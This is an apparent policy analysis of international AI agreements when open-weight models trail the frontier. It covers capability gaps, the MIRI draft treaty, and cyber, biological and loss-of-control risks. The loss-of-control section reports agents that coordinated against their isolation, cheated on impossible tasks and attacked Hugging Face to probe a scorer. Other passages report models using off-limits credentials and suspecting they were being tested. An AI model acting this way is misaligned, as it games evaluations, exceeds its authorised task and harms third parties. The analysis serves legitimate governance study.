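# What states would give up under an AI agreement when near-frontier models are already public

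## What is already public and what states could still give up

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to hold back the development of the most capable AI systems. Proposals usually focus on the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. But companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States publish models that trail the frontier by some months, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. A state that agreed to give up training frontier models would therefore still have a good deal of advanced AI, and so would every state that refused to sign.

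On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company, released a model named GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, downloaded it for testing from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. If a government had promised not to train frontier models, its defence ministry could still download and run GLM-5.2 in the same way without breaking that promise.

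CAISI downloaded a set of weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how a model responds. Training sets these numbers. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, teaches the model general patterns from a large body of data. Post-training is any later training, including fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to get answers or actions. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to inference, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that others can run inference and post-training themselves.

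The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. At full speed, one H100 would take about 186 years to complete that run, and about 2,200 would take a month. Chips run well below full speed in practice, so finishing in a month would require more of them.

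Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), another government body that tests models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The files are also easy to move. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights, which would fit on a portable drive at one byte each. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection, since a user who has the weights can often undo that training easily. An agreement could order public sites to stop hosting a model, which would make it harder for new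 users to get, but no inspector could establish that a state had deleted every copy.

A state still needs hardware to run public weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's newer data-centre chips, and a state with few of those could not serve the model to many users. The hardware needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

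### How far the public models trail

The capability gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates of the gap depend a good deal on the method used.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day of the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because every score is uncertain, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. It then applied a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the test had required a higher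 score outright, the average gap would have been six months. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5 (August 2025) and below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it is debatable which closed model it equals.

The newest estimate is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, which is close to Epoch's stricter test. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such figures grow daily until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights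 on 4 November.

Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind in cyber capabilities, which matter more to a security ministry than an average over many subjects. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and reported a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in fields such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, on which GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than the 4-to-7-month range suggests, falling below a seven-month-old closed model that was not itself at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the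 network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underrated them slightly.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Barry used Epoch's own cyber index and AISI used its own tasks, so comparing their results can't reliably show whether the gap has widened since July. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could slip to nine months behind. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model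 on another's outputs. This is a trade-press estimate, and Raschka's count from the following days shows no such slip yet.

Most of these figures are too small because they leave out two things. One is that developers can target public benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

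The other omission, of unreleased models, is more serious for an agreement. Epoch and Raschka can only date a closed model from its release, and both warn that developers may have had equal or better models earlier. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A state deciding whether to give up frontier training would care what a rival government could obtain from inside those laboratories, and nobody outside them has measured how far ahead their unreleased models are. Three to seven months is a fair estimate of the gap between published weights and released closed models, but the gap to the best unreleased models is probably longer.

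### What is left to give up

Existing public weights can't be recalled, so an agreement can only affect how later models are developed. States could agree to give up large training runs, large concentrations of chips, or research into better training methods. Limiting training runs is the earliest of these ideas. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty centered on a global compute cap, which would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. Public models were much weaker then. On Epoch's index, Yi-34B, an open-weight model from November 2023, scores 117, while OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.

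A later draft asks for all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which the four writers think could take decades. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their proposal, the MIRI draft for short, has fifteen articles. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement with the help of a technical body. The agreement would limit training, monitor chips and restrict research. It also provides for export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against those who try to build superintelligence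 anyway. States and companies could keep using the models they already have. The writers advocate a halt and believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, but they concede that the political will for their proposal does not exist. The draft is useful to a negotiator because it turns each concession into specific duties, which makes it possible to examine what states would give up.

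A state that gives up large training runs would be limited to models that already exist and whatever smaller runs can produce. The MIRI draft would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. For some time, the models already public would therefore probably be better than anything a party could lawfully train from scratch. Parties could also build on downloaded models, though MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists a separate, lower limit for post-training. If the home states of the open-weight developers joined and complied, the models available to the public would stop improving. If those states stayed out, signatories could keep downloading better models every few months, so they would give up little and the agreement would do little to restrain AI development worldwide.

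Chips differ from the other things a state could give up because it needs them for inference as well as for training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so a common ceiling on holdings would take far more from the United States than from China. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let states keep their chips but move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that of 16 H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) into facilities where inspectors can check its use. States would lose the freedom to use these clusters unobserved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that keeps its chips also keeps a short breakout time, the time it would need, after abandoning the agreement, to produce what the agreement forbids. If states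 dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

A limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of a fixed size would achieve after two years what had previously taken nine times as much computation. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of progress at the usual rate. Recent models with similar capability can also differ greatly in training computation. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scores within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index with about an eleventh of the estimated training computation, though Epoch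 labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi K2.5 appeared five months later. The draft would therefore restrict research on methods that greatly raise general capability or greatly reduce the computation it requires, but not on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable because better methods would continue to advance AI if states limited only computation.

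Scher and colleagues argued in November 2025 that states could keep using existing models only if they made an agreement before anyone had trained a system able to cause catastrophic harm through inference alone. A later agreement would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. Models have improved since then. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model published the following month, scores 146 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6 reached almost 152 in April 2026, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 set the record at 174 that November, as Bogaart and colleagues report. If open-weight models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, weights for a model about as capable as Fable 5.2 will be public by the middle of 2027, and an agreement signed after that would have to leave them in circulation.

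## Risks that a limit on frontier training still reduces

A limit on training can prevent only models that nobody has trained yet. A negotiator therefore needs to know which models each danger comes from to judge what a limit would achieve. If Z.ai or Moonshot has already published a dangerous model, a training limit does not reduce the danger from it, and states must rely on defences such as better-protected software. If the model exists only inside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a training limit does not remove it, but the company can still control who uses it. If the danger requires a more capable model than anyone has trained, a limit can prevent it.

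A limit that binds open-weight developers also stops them from training their own equivalents of today's closed models. This matters because the most alarming test results of 2026 come from those models.

### Cyberattack

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

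Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both from flaws it had discovered.

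OpenAI wrote the definition, ran these tests and judged the result, but a government body, AISI, has since obtained a similar result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test that AISI published in December on a simulated company network with no planted route of attack. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attacks. Some Windows protections were also off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, called the result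 a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Public models were well behind the leading closed models in cyberattack ability when AISI and CAISI last tested them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5, had completed one of AISI's multi-step network attacks from start to finish by May 2026. In July, the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on AISI's 32-step attack until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI and CAISI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results, which include ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind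 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

If open-weight developers needed the four to seven months that AISI measured in July to match Astra, a public equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. It may take longer, because AISI cautions that it cannot predict from this measurement whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

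Developers can also hold back particular skills. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to company figures reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified these scores, and the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. Anyone with the weights could probably restore some of the missing skill through post-training. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, but by that standard it could still publish a model that equals Astra.

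A training limit would leave attackers with every open-weight model published so far. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated network attacks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so the price would deter few of them. OpenAI would still have Astra and would still have to guard its weights and screen its users. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could not lawfully train a successor large enough to match Astra unless they found much more efficient methods.

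A limit on frontier training would give defenders more time to prepare for cyberattacks. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar ones. The extra time is valuable because defenders are already finding flaws this way. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer says that successive Claude models have left fewer and subtler flaws to find in the Firefox browser. He adds that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. A training limit would deny defenders further improvements of that kind, so it helps most if they use the time to repair systems with the models they have.

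### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic divides this risk into two levels, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

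Anthropic judges that no Claude model has reached CB-2, but it has become less sure. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and called its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 as well.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5, released in September, was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. It evidently saves experts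 a great deal of work but does not yet provide the judgement that developing a novel weapon would require. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would count as reaching it.

Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to those for novel weapons and automated AI research. Developers' thresholds are useful evidence, but an agreement that simply adopted them would let the companies change what states had promised.

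The evidence on how much open-weight models can help with chemistry and biology is indirect. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments and answering open-ended questions in both fields. GPT-5.2 came out that month, and CAISI later rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 as similar to it overall. Help of roughly that quality is therefore probably public already, although a general rating is weak evidence about biology in particular. Mythos 5 is a greater concern. If open-weight models trail it by the usual interval, the public will have a model of similar general ability by early 2027, without the safeguards that Anthropic relies on.

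These safeguards include watching for misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Moonshot could not block someone running Kimi on private servers.

A training limit could keep CB-2 capability from arriving, first in closed models and later in public ones. The case for a limit is stronger here than in cyber, because a software company can repair a flaw in days and nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that fast. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology in which attack takes few resources and defence is too difficult to keep up. A limit cannot take back the help with known weapons that public models already give, so states would have to make those weapons harder to build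 by other means, such as controlling materials.

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when it acts beyond what they have authorised and they cannot readily stop it. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 partly met this definition. It involved agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a command line. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cyber test called ExploitGym. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model the company described as highly persistent. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation.

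METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some tasks in the test were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board on a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in five days. Some risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to gather information for the others.

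About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the site from which CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, and much less to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. The agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

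The investigators' main finding was that hundreds of agents coordinated in a way OpenAI had tried to prevent. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. Some of the communication was also missing from their data, but the main finding does not depend on such details. METR did not find that the coordinating agents were trying to escape from OpenAI or gain power, and the activity died down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

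A ban on new training in early July would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had already trained the models. Only controls on inference, such as better isolation and monitoring, could have stopped it. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have stopped it. Someone who runs open-weight agents may use no safeguards. AISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro covered only cyber skill, so a government cannot use them to determine whether these models would behave the same way.

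Further training can even reduce this risk. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went after those targets in 56% of runs, and the newer Astra never did. Anthropic measured a similar improvement in a deliberately weakened test environment, where Mythos 5 used off-limits credentials or files in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. A halt in July would have left the world with the worse-behaved models. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of the measured improvement may therefore disappear outside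 the tests.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs teach models to misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nobody has established this yet, but if such runs do teach misbehavior, states could restrict only that kind of training.

Developers treat the training of new models as an especially dangerous period. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack and held back larger reinforcement learning runs until 28 August while it secured its training systems. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 as a precaution, to protect its weights better and raise its standards for the model's behaviour. A new model spends its first weeks inside the company that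 trains it, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* that misaligned models (those whose aims differ from what their developers intended) are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use within the company than through outside use.

The MIRI draft aims chiefly to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, but not a system capable enough to take power from humans permanently. They write in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in this way. If they are right, all of this risk comes from models that nobody had trained when they wrote, and a training limit reduces this risk more than it reduces any other.

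### Automated AI research

AI models that do the work of AI researchers could help a state or company reach every other dangerous capability sooner and with less computing power, though they would not harm anyone directly.

Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not dramatically sped up its progress. It also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its threshold for automated research, but thezvi disputes this. He cites a November estimate by METR that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. METR was estimating the effect of a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. At 1.9 times the speed, a year's research takes a little over six months. People still do much of the work, but this is a large effect for technology that Anthropic places below its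 threshold.

Faster research would weaken a cap on the size of training runs, such as the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, as it has historically, a developer could train a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 within that cap after about 19 months. If research went 1.9 times as fast and efficiency gains sped up equally, it would take about 10 months. Efficiency gains might not speed up that much, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Still, states might need to lower the cap within a year, even if they had designed it to last for several.

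A training limit would prevent companies from building models that are better at AI research, but they could keep using existing models to develop more efficient methods. States would have to restrict that research separately. The MIRI draft relies on there being few people who can do such work, a number Scher and colleagues put in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. If an open-weight model could do the same research, a government could secretly run thousands of copies of it, and inspectors would have nobody to interview. MIRI accepts that restrictions on research would become harder to verify if this ability spread widely.

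### Whether a limit would come too late

The case for restraint is strongest if one agrees with Scher and colleagues that public models can help criminals and perhaps terrorists, but only a much more capable system could end human control altogether. Halting frontier training would also prevent most later public releases, provided that open-weight developers had to stop as well. States would still have to tolerate today's public models, but they could avoid public versions of Astra and Mythos 5.2. They cannot safely wait for clearer evidence, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

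A sceptic could object that the dangerous models already exist. A thief could copy Astra's weights, or a developer elsewhere could publish an equally capable model before any treaty came into force. Users could also get more out of existing models by running them longer and with better software. A training limit would then constrain the most careful companies, which might otherwise have trained safer models, without reducing the capabilities already in use.

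Scher and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that an agreement must control inference as well as training if a model can either cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development.

The first condition may already hold for closed models. OpenAI found that Astra can attack well-protected systems by itself, which means a finished model can cause harm through inference. It is uncertain whether that harm would be catastrophic, since AISI's test had no active defenders and a narrow goal. A cautious negotiator should assume that it could be, and conclude that a treaty limiting only training is already out of date. While such models stay closed, the missing controls are fairly simple because only a few companies hold the weights. States could require these companies to screen users, monitor agents, protect the weights and never publish them. OpenAI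 and Anthropic already do much of this voluntarily.

If an equally capable model were published, states would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it, including those of governments that had not signed the agreement. A training limit agreed before then could still keep monitoring manageable, but by AISI's measure of the gap, there may be only a few months left.

The second condition is harder to judge because Scher and colleagues do not say how much automation counts as substantial. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research considerably at one company with abundant chips and skilled staff, but it does not show that the models could make similar progress without those staff.

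Several results would show that public models had passed the point where a limit on frontier training reduces these risks. The three models named in AISI's December results all belong to OpenAI, so the most direct test would be to run the best open-weight model on the same network, this time with active defenders and every protection switched on. Repeated success would be strong evidence. In biology, the equivalent would be an exercise like Anthropic's in which expert teams used an open-weight model and independent graders rated their plans feasible. In AI research, a small team could work for several months with only public models and a fixed supply of chips. If the team cut the computation needed for a given capability much faster than the historical rate of two-thirds a year, and the models did most of the work, a cap on training runs would no longer hold back progress for long.

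## What restraint costs and what it buys when the gap is small

A state that stops training frontier models can still use public models that are a few months behind. When the capability gap is small, the state therefore loses little by stopping. But its promise also seems to be worth little to other states, because it and its rivals can still download nearly everything it has promised not to build. This small-gap paradox holds when only one state behind the frontier stops. It fails when every state able to train frontier models stops together, as simple arithmetic shows.

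### The cost of relying on public models

If the frontier rises by r index points a year and public models trail it by g months, a state that relies on public models is r × g ÷ 12 points behind. Epoch AI estimates that r is about 14 on its Capabilities Index. It fitted a straight line through the 13 models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. That period begins when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. With a four-month gap, the state is about 4.7 points behind.

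That figure is probably too low. Epoch AI compared scores directly for January to May 2026 and found that the best open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The four-month gap comes from Epoch's lenient test. Under its stricter test the gap is six months, which would give 7 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

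Treating g as constant is reasonable while developers keep publishing. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The lag has varied between roughly two and six months without a clear trend.

### One follower stops

If a state whose laboratories train strong but not leading models stops training while everyone else continues to train and publish, it gives up only 5 to 8 points on the index, even if its laboratories would otherwise have reached the frontier. The gap stays about the same each year because the public models it uses instead improve as fast as the frontier does. If its own models were no better than the public ones, it gives up nothing on the index, though it would lose skilled staff and the ability to restart quickly.

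Other states gain almost nothing from the follower's restraint. The same American laboratories still reach each new level of capability on the same day, and it becomes public a few months later. A government that paid the follower to stop would change who trains frontier models but would not delay them.

The exception is a follower whose companies publish the best open weights, as China's do. If Chinese developers stopped, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain public, but later public models would come from slower publishers such as Amazon. The gap might then settle nearer Ergo's six months than Kimi K3.1 Pro's three, a difference of about 3 index points. Even that difference could shrink, because other companies also publish. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same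 week in November that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

### The leader stops alone

The United States is in a different position because its companies lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. By the following summer the gap may have been slightly shorter. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data. An American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had first passed that score on 5 March, about four and a half months earlier. Kimi K3's score could plausibly be anywhere from 155 to 160, so the true lag could be noticeably longer or shorter.

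At 14 points a year, a six-month lead equals 7 points. If the United States stopped for two years and a Chinese company kept up the usual pace, that company would catch up after six months and finish 21 points ahead. In exchange, the pause would delay the world's arrival at each new level of capability by about six months.

Freezing the American frontier might slow Chinese progress, some of which appears to depend on distilling new American models. But Chinese companies could still learn from the models already on sale, so they would probably catch up with those models on schedule and slow down only afterwards.

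The United States could also download whatever those companies published, so it would be behind only on what they kept private. But this is a weak safeguard, because a company that has taken the lead has more reason to withhold its weights, and Moonshot already says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. Restraint is therefore still risky for the leader when the gap is small, since it could pause alone only briefly before a rival passed it.

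If only one company stopped, the delay would be even shorter. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 on Epoch's index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The lead changed again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An American pause would have to bind all three companies, because they are so close that the other two would replace a missing one within weeks.

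### Every capable state stops

If every state able to train frontier models stops for two years, the world forgoes about 28 points of progress on Epoch's scale, at 14 points a year. The size of the gap does not affect this figure, because the frontier that public models follow has stopped advancing. Twenty-eight points is roughly the difference between the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

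States would lose the use of all those better models, but none would fall behind the others as a follower or leader that stopped alone would. Scher and colleagues concede that under their agreement states would forgo beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also expect the agreement to open some routes to authoritarian abuse, though fewer than the present course would. They count the American technological lead as another loss. The United States would start the halt ahead, but it could not train larger models to stay there, and followers might catch up through the smaller training runs that the agreement permits.

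The benefit is equally large. If the halt held, nobody would train a more capable model for two years, secretly or openly. How valuable that is depends on how dangerous one expects the next 28 points to be. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They add that a halt would also guard against mass unemployment and instability between states, so a government could support it without sharing their fear of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks the next two years of models will be safe and useful would see mostly drawbacks. In either case, the promise is not trivial, so the small-gap paradox does not apply.

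An agreement between only the United States and China falls between these cases. Scher and colleagues estimated that without global enforcement it would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. That is much longer than six months, but a third country could now catch up faster by downloading Chinese or American weights, which are a few months behind the frontier, and studying how they work. To go further, it would still need chips and skilled people that few countries have.

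### The last state to sign

When all but one of the capable states have stopped training frontier models, the remaining one gains bargaining power. In ordinary competition, training its own frontier models might put it 5 to 8 points ahead of states that rely on public ones. If all the others stop for two years, it can build a lead of up to 28 points, less whatever lag it started with. Its refusal to stop would also cut the halt short for everyone else. A promise to stop is worth almost nothing when the first state makes it and nearly the whole halt when the last one does, so each state has a reason to wait.

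A payment can resolve this only if both sides gain from it. Let v be the value to the paying states of delaying the frontier by one month, d the number of months of delay that one more signature adds, and q the probability that the new signatory keeps its promise. The payers should offer at most q × d × v. The signatory should accept no less than c, its cost of stopping minus the value of the extra safety it gains. The two sides can agree on a price only if c is below q × d × v. If a state could never have trained a frontier model, its d is zero and its promise is worth nothing to the payers by this measure.

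In an example with invented figures, a coalition values each month of delay at $5 billion and asks a follower four months behind the frontier to stop for two years. While other states continue to train and publish, stopping would cost the follower $3 billion and would not delay the frontier at all. The coalition should therefore pay nothing, so no deal is possible.

If every other state has stopped, the follower would pass the frozen frontier after four months. Its signature would extend that delay to 24 months, so d is 20. With an 80% chance that the follower keeps its promise, the coalition could pay up to 0.8 × 20 × $5 billion, or $80 billion. The follower's cost has also risen, say to $30 billion, because it would give up the chance to lead alone by signing. Any price between $30 billion and $80 billion would suit both sides, and the follower would ask for close to $80 billion.

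Now suppose there are five such followers, each waiting to sign last. If each demanded $80 billion, the coalition would have to pay $400 billion for a complete two-year halt that is worth only $120 billion to it (24 months × $5 billion). The coalition could avoid this by drafting a treaty that takes effect only when all five have signed. A follower could still bluff, but if it refused to sign, it would face the same competition as before because nobody else would have stopped. If this reduced each follower's cost of joining to $10 billion, the coalition could recruit all five for a little over $50 billion.

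More signatories also make verification more important. If each of the five has an 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five will is only about one in three. One cheat would cut the delay to four months, so the expected delay is about 10.5 months, worth $53 billion to the coalition and barely enough to cover the followers' costs. If inspections raised each state's reliability to 95%, the expected delay would be about 19.5 months, worth $97 billion. The inspections would therefore be worthwhile for the coalition if they cost less than $44 billion.

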